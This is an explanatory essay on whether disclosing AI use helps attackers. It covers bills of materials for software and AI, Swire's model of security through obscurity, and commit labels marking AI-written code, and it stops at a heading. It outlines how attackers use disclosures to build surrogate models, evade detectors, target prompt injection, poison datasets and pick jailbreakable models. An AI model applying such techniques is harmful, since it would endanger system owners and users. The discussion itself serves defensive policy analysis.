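# Disclosing the use of AI, and what the disclosure tells attackers

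## What is disclosed about AI use, and when secrecy protects a system

Disclosure of AI use means telling outsiders where an organisation uses artificial intelligence, what the system consists of, how well it performs and how it has failed. Developers publish documents about their models, software companies list the models in their products, programmers mark code written with the help of AI tools, and public bodies tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them. This information is useful to buyers, regulators, researchers and the people affected, but also to attackers. How much it helps attackers is a new version of an old dispute in computer security over whether keeping a system's workings secret protects it.

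Published AI research can help both defenders and attackers. In 2018 Hung Le and colleagues published a paper on URLNet, a neural network that recognises malicious web addresses. Anyone who defends a network could use it to build a better filter. Around 2020, AI researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used the paper to attack the company's own deep learning model, which detected traffic between malware and the people who control it. Working from the paper, they trained a stand-in on data similar to the production model's and reached similar performance. They then crafted malicious samples, queried the model and adjusted the samples until the model missed them. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and still updates, lists the test as an exercise, not an incident. The team presumably had an advantage over outsiders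 because it knew what the company's training data looked like.

### What organisations disclose, and what attackers take from it

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models, datasets and their origins. A commit label is a line in the record of a code change saying that an AI tool helped to write it. Developers describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards in a model card, and do the same for a whole AI product in a system card. Public notices tell people that an AI helps to judge their case. When something goes wrong, an organisation may file an incident report, and a software flaw may get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Other information becomes public as a by-product. For example, a settings file in an open code repository can show which tools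 an AI agent (a program that lets a model take actions) has permission to use.

Attackers can use disclosed information to decide whom or what to attack (target selection) or to fit an attack to a target they have already chosen (attack tailoring). One line in a software bill of materials (SBOM) can serve either purpose. A criminal who has a working exploit for a component will search for companies that run it, while one who has already picked a company for its money will search that company's SBOM for a way in.

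MITRE's entry on searching open technical databases describes attackers who read research papers, preprints and company blogs to learn how and where a victim uses AI, then either pick targets or sharpen an existing attack. MITRE says blogs often reveal more practical details than papers do, such as the frameworks a team has chosen. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker build a more realistic surrogate model, a stand-in on which to prepare an attack before using it on the real one. A separate entry covers learning the model family, the general type of model behind a product. An attacker may find this in documentation, but can also work it out by sending the system carefully built examples and studying its answers, so a company that deletes the model's name from its documentation blocks only the first method. In April 2026 MITRE added an entry on the public settings files of AI agents,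 which can contain instructions, tool lists and sometimes passwords.

The catalogue grades these techniques by maturity. Searching technical documents is "Demonstrated", learning the model family is only "Feasible", and collecting public AI artifacts such as models, data and configurations is "Realized". MITRE also lists ways to get information without any disclosure. For instance, an attacker can email an organisation's service addresses and study the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox.

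As a countermeasure, MITRE advises organisations to limit what they release about the AI in their products. It suggests they consider withholding even researchers' names and department structures, from which an outsider might infer the techniques in use. But MITRE also tells developers to sign their SBOMs and AIBOMs cryptographically, and reports that the ATLAS community uses open forums to share good practice on AI bills of materials. Whether the two pieces of advice are compatible depends on who receives the list, since a developer can give a signed AIBOM to a customer without publishing it on a website.

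The problem is most acute in reports of failures. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies what targets of prompt injection do with the attacks they receive. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. To repair a defence, its owner needs the input that got through and the model's response to it. *What Victims Take Away* points out that this record is also a supply of attacks.

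### Kerckhoffs's principle and what it leaves open

MITRE's advice to publish less conflicts with a long tradition in security engineering. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the tradition to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy and should cause its users no trouble if the enemy captures it. The modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later expressed the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used."

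*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) illustrates why the key must stay secret even when the system is public, using a toy cipher that turns the letters of the alphabet into consecutive numbers. The rule is the system, and the number that stands for A is the key. An eavesdropper who knows the rule has only 26 possible keys to try. Modern ciphers work the same way but have far more possible keys. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, so the designer can safely publish the rule as long as the key stays secret.

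*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. First, people can use different keys in different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, but they cannot easily vary the algorithm. Second, the owner of a random key can calculate how much work it takes to guess, but nobody can calculate how long an adversary will need to guess which algorithm is running. Most of the facts in AI disclosures would make poor keys by both tests, because a company cannot change the model behind its product every day or calculate how soon somebody will identify it.

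Secrecy still has some value. Hall and colleagues grant that the intuition behind hiding a system is technically correct, since a designer who builds in the best available protections and then declines to explain them leaves the attacker with extra work. Security engineers object to security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers' ignorance as the main protection. It is risky and breeds false confidence, and it weakens security over time because a closed design gets less scrutiny. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a hostile finder may already have it. Publication pushes the owner to repair the flaw and lets other designers avoid the same mistake. Hall and colleagues add a caveat from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people really study it and developers fix what they find. Apart from catching bugs, they argue that people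 need institutions that let somebody check the technology on their behalf, because they cannot opt out of banking or of algorithmic decisions about them, and most cannot judge the technology for themselves.

The tradition does not require anyone to publish everything at once. In full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes all the details immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, and tells the public after a delay. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as the accepted practice, and they call openness a paradigm for reasoning about whom to tell what, not a set of rules. They also concede that much of this wisdom is passed on through folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. It rests more on professional experience than on measurement. Where researchers have measured the effects, as in *Information Disclosure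 and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, full disclosure brought faster and wider attacks.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Governments have often favoured secrecy by default. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, for fear of handing terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, answered that secrecy usually contributes only a false sense of security. That same summer Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, published a model for judging when engineers are right that there is "no security through obscurity" and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships". His *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) framed the issue as how far Kerckhoffs's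 assumption generalises beyond the ciphers for which he made it.

Swire had worked out the variables in his 2001 draft, mostly by way of a pit covered with leaves.

The starting point is how well a hidden defence stops a first attack, and secrecy adds something only where the defence depends on surprise. A hidden pit catches a trespasser who has never walked the path, whereas a high wall is visible from far away and depends on its strength.

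How well secrecy protects a system also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to tampering, eleven of which the designer has rigged to freeze the program permanently. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it. An attacker with twelve copies can move to another copy after each failure, and so will certainly find the open route, on average on the sixth or seventh try.

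Repetition helps attackers only if they learn from each attempt. Someone who falls into a pit learns where it is, but a hidden camera can film a hundred burglars without any of them finding it. Swire therefore exempts surveillance, including the tools that detect intruders on a network, from his general case for openness. Attackers may also share what they learn. A soldier in a pit had no radio to warn others, whereas a hacker can tell others about a discovery within the hour. But Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that such news often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed scripts they did not understand and were stuck if a step failed.

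Defenders also adapt. They can fill in old pits and dig new ones at random between attacks, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before, just as changing a password makes the old one useless. They can also use what they learn from attacks to build a stronger defense. Openness helps with this because more people see the weakness and the owner has more reason to fix it. Swire combines the number of attacks, how much attackers learn and how much they share into a single measure of how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Secrecy is more useful when the resemblance is closer.

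At one extreme, a lone trespasser faces a deadly pit. The trespasser gets one attempt and is killed on first contact, so learns nothing to use later. No word gets out, and the defender can move the pit before anyone else arrives. Publishing a map would help only trespassers. Swire's closest computing example is an attack on a power grid with several control centres, where attackers cannot learn how the whole grid will respond by probing one part and cannot rehearse the full attack.

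The other extreme is "Openfirewall", an imaginary firewall that any company can buy. Every installation faces a stream of probes that take almost no effort. A hacker can tell at once when one gets through, and earns "hacker glory" by explaining the method to others. The makers have a reputation to protect and can patch the product. Hiding the design would delay attackers only briefly, but it would deprive the makers of outside help for as long as the product is on sale.

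According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's 2004 version sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

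Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching hostile ones, and when no chain of command can order a fix. All three conditions apply to the maker of a popular AI product, though none applies to an army. This is a reason to expect that some disclosures about AI will belong in the difficult corner of the table, where both attackers and defenders gain a good deal.

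Critics found the model hard to apply. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from disclosure, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed, in a comment under the post, that the estimate is often hard to make. Shostack also pointed to an underground market in information about flaws. Outsiders cannot judge how good that information is, but if it is good, publication tells attackers little they don't already know.

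Another objection, more relevant to AI, came from Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity, who argued that software never faces a true first attack because an attacker can run any program as often as an attack requires. Swire replied, in an exchange that Aitel continued in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), that software sometimes runs on someone else's machine, where the attacker doesn't have continuous access to it. Many AI models now run this way, and their owners can limit how many questions a stranger may ask. MITRE recommends such limits but warns that they may not stop attacks prepared offline. An attacker can prepare offline by testing an attack many times on a surrogate model before trying it on the real system. If a disclosure helps the attacker build a good surrogate, the attack on the real system is, in Swire's terms, a repeated attack rather than a first one.

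### Why lessons from software flaws may not carry over

Swire wrote about defences. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, asked a related question, whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse. They were responding to the case of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. Richard Socher of Salesforce first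 objected that such models were not dangerous. Later, when defending the full release of his own team's model, he accepted that they were and argued that the danger was a reason for more openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both camps were borrowing conclusions as well as vocabulary. Of the factors they identify on the attacker's side, the most important is counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers. They deliberately exclude the possibility that another researcher would soon have published the same result, and ask instead what decision a researcher would want the whole field to adopt. The other factor is the attacker's ability to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers read such work, whether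 it contains everything they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use, for example by learning from a detector's design how to avoid it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it themselves. Within a release, a new idea helps the highly skilled, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford the computing to train one.

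The same two factors apply to defenders, who may already know what is disclosed or be unable to use it. Three more apply only to defenders: how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

Nearly every factor favors disclosing software flaws. New ones turn up constantly, so attackers may well find a given flaw on their own. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. He showed how to use an ordinary key to work out the master key that opens every door in a building. He had followed the habits of computer security, where repairs are cheap, but the only complete remedy here was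 to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much misuse of AI resembles the locks, or is even harder to fix. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection does not fully solve the problem. When the team behind Grover, a model for generating fake news, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that passed were harder to detect, and a detector for cloned voices might require the surveillance of ordinary calls. Defenders may also gain little from publication because they are often large technology companies, the organisations most likely to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant share of AI cases,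 and more often than in computer security.

Their conclusion is based only on security and leaves out scientific and economic benefits and public oversight, any of which might tip the decision towards publishing. Their subject also differs slightly from the one here, because a paper on voice cloning gives criminals a tool, whereas an AIBOM or a public notice describes a possible target. The same factors apply to both, but the tentative conclusion does not automatically apply to AIBOMs and notices. Some of the weaknesses that an AIBOM exposes are in ordinary software and have ordinary patches, but others are in the model, which is harder to patch.

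### Four questions for any disclosure

Taken together, these arguments leave four things to find out about a disclosure.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the information in published research was easily available anyway. The underground market Shostack describes raises the same question for software flaws, and MITRE's entries on probing a model or emailing an inbox raise it for AI products. The effort needed to find the information matters as much as whether it can be found. Even if one determined attacker can find a fact in a day, publishing it may still help thousands of others if they get it in a sorted, searchable form, because attackers choose targets by comparing many candidates at once.

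A catalogue entry establishes that an attacker could use a document, and the URLNet exercise shows that a well-placed team did so in a test, but neither shows that a criminal has done so against a victim. Such evidence is hard to get because attackers rarely explain what they read beforehand, so its absence is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

Disclosure is more likely to improve security when defenders can act on it. A list of components, for example, helps a customer who can replace a faulty one. Disclosing a weakness that has no remedy may inform the public without making anyone safer, and in that case the argument for publishing has to rest on accountability or fairness.

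A delay or a smaller audience may preserve the benefit of disclosure. Coordinated disclosure relies on delay, while tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail, for example the full record to a regulator and a summary to the public. Swire's 2006 sequel, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, proposed something similar for data breaches, with letters to the people affected by a serious breach, especially if they can take concrete steps, and a report to an agency for lesser ones. It also separates an organisation's security motive for silence from its competitive motive, so a company's own opinion of how few people need to know deserves some suspicion. Keeping the audience small can also be impractical. Swire's example in 2001 was a flaw in Microsoft Outlook. To fix it quietly, Microsoft would have had to tell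 at least thousands of service representatives, perhaps millions, and he doubted that the news could reach them all without reaching hackers too.

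## Ingredient lists for software and AI systems

To fix a software flaw, people have to know which products contain it. This is often hard, because developers build most programs from parts that other people wrote, and those parts have parts of their own. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists them. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published the latest government guidance on what to put in an SBOM, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. It wrote the guidance with 17 partners, including the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, India and Japan.

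The guidance has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer and licence, the components it depends on, identifiers for looking it up in vulnerability databases, and a hash with the method for computing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine fields describe the list itself, such as who made it, when and with what tool. The 2021 version asked only for the top layer of components. The new version asks for every layer, so that customers can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them.

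### A flaw in one library

Suppose a hospital uses 400 software products, and researchers announce a serious flaw in a small library that reads image files. Without software bills of materials (SBOMs), the hospital has to ask every supplier whether its product contains the library, then wait for the answers. With SBOMs, it searches its own records and finds eleven products that do. It can disconnect the most exposed ones the same afternoon and press the suppliers for patches. Some suppliers may also state in a machine-readable advisory that attackers cannot exploit the flaw in their product, which saves the hospital unnecessary work.

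NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that led the early work on SBOMs, said in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021) that SBOMs cut this search from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Joshua Corman, an early champion of SBOMs, discussed Log4j, a widely used logging library in which researchers found a severe flaw in 2021, in a ReversingLabs podcast interview, *SBOM skeptics and talks about the importance of software supply chain transparency* (2023). He said that even a list with the wrong version number could narrow the search from 20,000 devices to perhaps 200. Neither gave measurements to support these figures.

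An attacker who reads the same eleven SBOMs learns which products contain the library, but not who uses those products. To find the hospital, the attacker has to combine the SBOMs with other information, such as the suppliers' customer stories or a scan of the internet for machines that run the products. The attacker doesn't need that extra step when an organisation publishes a list of what it runs itself. For example, an attacker can learn from an online service's own SBOM both that the component is in use and that the service is a target.

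### The dispute over roadmaps for attackers

Critics call SBOMs a roadmap for attackers. The fullest case for this is *Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements and Considerations, Concerns and Questions*, which Hoole and Angelo, then at the software company Micro Focus, wrote in 2021 after NTIA asked for comments. In their example, a product called Alpha uses component A, which uses B, which uses C, which uses D. When D's maker announces a flaw and a fix, C's maker takes 4 days to adopt the fix. B's maker then takes 7 days, A's takes 14 and Alpha's takes 28, each waiting for the one before, so Alpha's customers wait 53 days. An attacker with Alpha's full SBOM knows from the first day that Alpha contains D, and has more than seven weeks to build and use an exploit.

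These durations are estimates. The delay exists whether or not anyone publishes a list, and publication only changes who knows that Alpha is exposed. Hoole and Angelo acknowledge that Alpha's customers would know too and could set up temporary protections. But customers cannot repair the software themselves, so they have "great visibility, but no empowerment to handle" the flaw.

Hoole and Angelo's other argument is harder to answer. If all suppliers published SBOMs, an attacker could choose a group of targets, collect the lists for the software they have in common, and look for a component that appears in all of them, perhaps several layers down. The attacker could then search that component for a flaw nobody else has found. The hospital in the example starts its search when somebody announces a flaw, so until then it would have nothing to search for, while the attacker would already be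 using the lists. Defenders could also use the lists to find components that many products share and pay to have them audited, but this takes money and organisation.

Hoole and Angelo also argue that published SBOMs make reconnaissance easier for less capable attackers. They rank attackers on a scale from children to nation states and expect publication to lower the skill an attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that publication most helps people who can use knowledge but could not have found it themselves.

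In November 2022 the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, suggested to the White House budget office that software bills of materials (SBOMs) could raise the risk of attacks on undiscovered flaws. A year later Jamil Jaffer, who directs the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, told a congressional subcommittee that exposing everything in a bill of materials "gives our adversaries information about what to go after", though he also saw benefits. ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'* reported his testimony and a reply from Chris Hughes, a security adviser and CISA fellow. Hughes accepted that there was some truth in the argument that SBOMs give attackers a roadmap, but said attackers were already doing well without them.

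NTIA also concedes that attackers can use SBOMs, but says defenders benefit far more. It gives three reasons why attackers gain little. First, mass attacks such as WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, need no advance knowledge of their victims. This is true, but it does not address attackers who choose their targets. Second, open-source licences have long required companies to disclose many components in human-readable notices. These help someone studying one product, but are much less convenient than machine-readable lists for comparing thousands. Third, and most relevant to whether publication adds to the danger, attackers and their tools can identify components anyway.

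Corman replies more on principle, arguing that security specialists reject security through obscurity almost everywhere else, for example by publishing CVEs and catalogues of attackers' methods. He suspects that many suppliers resist SBOMs because they have broken open-source licences, rely on old components that would cost too much to replace, or don't want to answer to customers every time a flaw becomes public. Such motives would fit Swire's warning that companies may have competitive as well as security reasons for silence, but they would not make the objection wrong. The comparison with CVEs is also imperfect, because coordinated disclosure gives the owner of a flawed product a chance to fix it before the CVE appears, whereas an SBOM can direct attackers to components whose flaws nobody has found yet.

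### Whether attackers can find the components anyway

NTIA's claim is largely right for software that customers install. CISA notes that analysis tools can generate an SBOM from a finished program, and suggests using them to catch components missing from a supplier's list. Corman describes companies that reconstruct the contents of old software and embedded devices, sometimes approximately and sometimes very precisely. Anybody who buys a router or downloads an app can attempt the same. NTIA adds that this work is often difficult, disruptive or even unlawful for defenders. Criminals have less reason to worry about the law, so withholding the list may hinder honest customers more than attackers.

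SBOMs save attackers more work when there are more products to analyse. An attacker who has already chosen a company and knows which remote-access program it uses will analyse that program with or without an SBOM. Without SBOMs, an attacker looking for a component that thousands of products share would have to obtain and analyse them all. The reply that attackers can analyse software themselves is therefore stronger against the fear that SBOMs help them tailor attacks than against the fear that SBOMs help them choose targets.

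It fails for software that never leaves its owner's servers. Outsiders can analyse only what the service sends back, which may reveal some of the components but is unlikely to reveal a small library four layers down in the dependencies. Hoole and Angelo see obvious advantages in tracking open-source components, and their doubts are only about publishing SBOMs for systems that are not publicly available.

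Defenders also benefit less from ingredient lists for hosted services, because only the operator can patch the service, and it can do so for every customer at once. CISA warns that these services change so often that issuing a new list for every change could overwhelm both producer and recipient. A customer who learns that a service contains a flawed library can still stop sending it sensitive data or demand a date for the repair, but the supplier can share the list privately for that purpose. There is therefore good reason to give customers the SBOM of a hosted service, but little reason to publish it online.

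Some operators publish their lists anyway. Corman's favourite example is JupiterOne, a security company that published its full SBOM to show it had nothing to hide. The company changes its software often, which gives some protection because an attacker's copy of the list soon goes out of date, much as Swire's defender can keep moving the pits.

Many AI products run only on their owners' servers. An outsider can sometimes identify a product's hidden model by querying it, but cannot easily learn which datasets and outside services the product relies on.

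### What an AI bill of materials adds

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". The 50 elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and fall into seven categories, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements are not mandatory, despite being called "minimum", and the working group does not say who should receive the list.

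Many AI products adapt a model that someone else trained. The G7 list includes each model's producer, version and lineage (the earlier models it derives from). If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave), a company with this record can trace every product built on that model. An attacker can use the same record to choose a surrogate model to practise on. If the base model is free to download, the attacker can prepare attacks on a private copy without the company noticing. If it is a commercial service, the attacker can open an account and test attacks there, subject to the provider's limits and monitoring.

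A customer can use the hash of a model file to check that nobody has tampered with the file. But if the model is an unmodified public one, the hash can also reveal a name the company has withheld, because anyone can compute the hashes of public models and look for a match.

The dataset entries in an AIBOM include where the data came from, how the developer collected and processed it, and how sensitive it is. When someone finds that a dataset contains poisoned material, planted to corrupt the models trained on it, the AIBOM's owner can see which models used that dataset. Attackers can use the same entries to learn which public sources a developer relies on and plant material there, though this works only if the developer collects from those sources again. The sensitivity entry may also help attackers choose targets. It can show that a model was trained on medical or financial records, which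 attackers may then try to extract, since models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

The G7 list also covers fine-tuning (further training that adapts a base model to a task), including the type of reinforcement learning used. A buyer can learn from this that the supplier has changed the model, so safety tests of the original may no longer apply. This entry helps an attacker less than the others, because the name of a training method is not enough to reproduce the model without the data.

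The entries on outside services are probably the most useful for tailoring an attack. They list the external services the system calls, how its agents communicate, and whether it draws on web pages for its answers. Customers can use this information to check where their data goes and whether a breach at another company affects them. It also shows attackers where the system takes in outside text, so they know where to attempt prompt injection, and which supplier they could compromise to reach the system indirectly.

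Security controls are another such entry, since listing a product's filters and prompt-injection defences lets buyers compare it with others but also lets attackers prepare. The group also considered an entry for how much a system can do on its own. This would help owners judge the damage a compromise could cause, but it would equally help attackers choose targets. The group left it out for now, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

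Defenders currently get less from the entries on models and datasets than from those on ordinary software. The hospital's search worked because the announcement of the flaw and the SBOMs identified the library the same way. When the US Army asked in 2024 for tools to produce AIBOMs, the security firm Trail of Bits replied in *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* that no robust database of weaknesses in models and their data existed. It also warned that a fixed list cannot capture everything that happens in training, such as whether an attacker controlled the order in which a model received its data.

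### The Institute for Security and Technology's proposal

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a June memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a shorter list. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and later CISA. He and Nick Leiserson argue that the G7's elements (48 by their count) cannot serve as a minimum because none is mandatory. They also find some elements, including security controls, too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

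The memo suggests 21 fields for officials to consider on top of a full software bill of materials (SBOM), covering the identity, integrity, licences and origins of datasets and models. It leaves out security controls on the grounds that describing them in a standard way needs more work. It does not discuss what attackers could do with any of the fields.

Friedman and Leiserson expect many entries to stay blank because many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. This information will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". CISA goes further for ordinary SBOMs and tells SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. It also wants recipients to have a way to ask about withheld security information. A supplier could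 therefore publish a partial list and answer questions about the rest in private, which would be a simple form of tiered disclosure.

The memo also describes an arrangement in which the supplier would keep the list private, but a government or corporate buyer would require the supplier to maintain it, check it when new risks emerge and answer questions about it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components, and Congress already makes contractors certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Similarly, a European customer could ask for proof that the training data met privacy rules without learning where all of it came from.

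This would leave attackers with far less to read. But Friedman and Leiserson want it only as a first stage, because customers would have to ask the supplier about every new threat and trust the answer. In the hospital example, this would bring back much of the delay that SBOMs remove. The memo's model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to start putting AIBOMs into contracts. In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape 'ingredient lists' for AI models*, Friedman said that AIBOMs would not solve every AI security problem and that SBOMs have limits too.

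### When a complete list is not enough

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, describe three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that started with an AIBOM and moved beyond it. For the first, called Smurf, the team designed a detailed form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. They found that completely documenting a model did not necessarily mean anybody understood its security. Many answers relied on claims by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale.

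In the second pilot, OPAL, the team applied the form to the laboratory's own AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had not released. The team concluded that a bill of materials can list a system's parts but cannot show how they combine to create a weakness. They recommended tying every question to a specific threat and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

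The third pilot replaced most of the form with automatic tests. The resulting AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework has 41 fields, many of which hold evidence from a scan. The team tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The scanner blocked a file in a format that can run malicious code when loaded, and rejected a model file in which the team had changed one byte. A test for contaminated training data was less convincing. With only 30 examples, it scored 0.65 on contaminated data and 0.51 on the control, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues say that such tests should only flag models for closer inspection.

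The finding about complete documentation comes from one laboratory's experience. The team did not compare the security of documented and undocumented systems, and it was proposing its own framework. Still, the obstacles it met in the OPAL pilot are to be expected if suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets.

The finding affects attackers too, but less, because they need to find only one way the parts could fail together, while defenders need to understand all of them. An incomplete or poorly understood list may therefore still be enough for an attack. The AIRS results could be more useful to attackers than a list of parts, because a published score for how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass its safeguards) would show them which models to try first.

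An attacker may also want to falsify a list. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn that an adversary can forge an AIBOM, or use it to conceal a malicious component, if it has no digital signature or tamper-proof record. They also cite studies in which different tools produced different SBOMs for the same software, so even an honest list can mislead a customer who assumes that an unlisted component is absent from the software.

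### Who receives the lists

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software and connected devices, to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a reference page on the EU's cybersecurity rules, notes that they don't have to publish it. They must show it to market supervision authorities that give a reason for asking. According to the Act's recitals, everyone who applies the law must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, and the European Commission may specify the SBOM's format and contents.

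The Act requires only the top layer of components. In Hoole and Angelo's example, Alpha's SBOM would have to include A but not B, C or D. An attacker, regulator or customer with only this minimum list could not use it to find the flaw in D. CISA's guidance is to list the whole chain, which makes the list more useful for defence but also more useful to attackers if it leaks.

US federal rules have become looser. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity told officials to write guidance under which suppliers would give buyers an SBOM, directly or by publishing it on a website. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring all agencies to obtain a standard security statement from their software suppliers. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), each agency can now decide whether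 its contracts will require an SBOM on request. An agency that wants one from a cloud provider should ask for the components of the live production system. Outsiders find this information the hardest to work out, but it goes only to the agency.

The rule for medical devices is firmer. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration require an SBOM, and Corman said in 2023 that from October of that year the agency could reject applications without one. The SBOM again goes to a regulator. For AI, Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation on a system's architecture, training data and testing, but not an AIBOM as such.

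None of these rules requires publication. CISA lets suppliers withhold SBOMs from unauthorised parties as long as authorised parties can share them and load them into trusted security tools. It lists a public repository as one of several ways to deliver them.

Sharing SBOMs privately also has problems. Hoole and Angelo point out that a recipient can leak an SBOM by photographing the screen, and that customers who don't receive one are worse off than those who do. They also expected that if a supplier gave its SBOM to the US government, other governments would demand it too and could close their markets to a supplier that refused. An authority that gathers SBOMs from many suppliers also creates a collection that an attacker could search for shared components. The EU's rule reduces this danger because manufacturers keep their own SBOMs until an authority asks for them.

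Neither critics nor supporters of SBOMs cite an attack that used a published SBOM or AIBOM. We can infer little about the size of the danger from this, because the rules send most lists to buyers and regulators, so attackers have few to read. The attacks that come up in the debate, such as WannaCry and those that exploited Log4j, show that attackers can succeed without lists, but lists could still help them.

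The evidence for the benefits is also thin. *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?*, a defence of SBOMs from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, argues that critics unfairly put the whole burden of proof on supporters, but acknowledges that both sides urgently need evidence. It cites a study of several thousand SBOMs, many of which lacked basic information such as component names and versions. A hospital that searched such lists for a flawed library could miss some of the products that contain it.

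## Commit labels that mark code as written by AI

A commit label gives information about how people wrote a program, which a bill of materials does not. Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each change as a "commit" with the author's name, the date and a short message. When an AI tool helps with a change, the tool or the programmer can add a line saying so at the end of the message. The blogger finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", followed by an Anthropic email address. Other tools, such as Devin, can submit work from their own accounts.

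Anyone who can read a repository can read its labels, which usually means the company's own staff for a private repository and everyone for a public one. Git does not check whether a label is true, so programmers can delete one before they commit or type one by hand. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the histories of 7,643 public repositories for traces of AI tools and treated every label as a declaration, not as proof. They had to discard 29 security advisories because their software had misidentified two human contributors named Devin as the AI agent of the same name.

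Labels also disappear by accident. Maintainers often combine several commits into one when they accept a contribution (a "squash merge"), and the new message may leave out the old labels. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, add no label by default, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). But an author cannot reliably withdraw a label once it is in a public history, because others may already have copied the repository.

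### Vibe Security Radar

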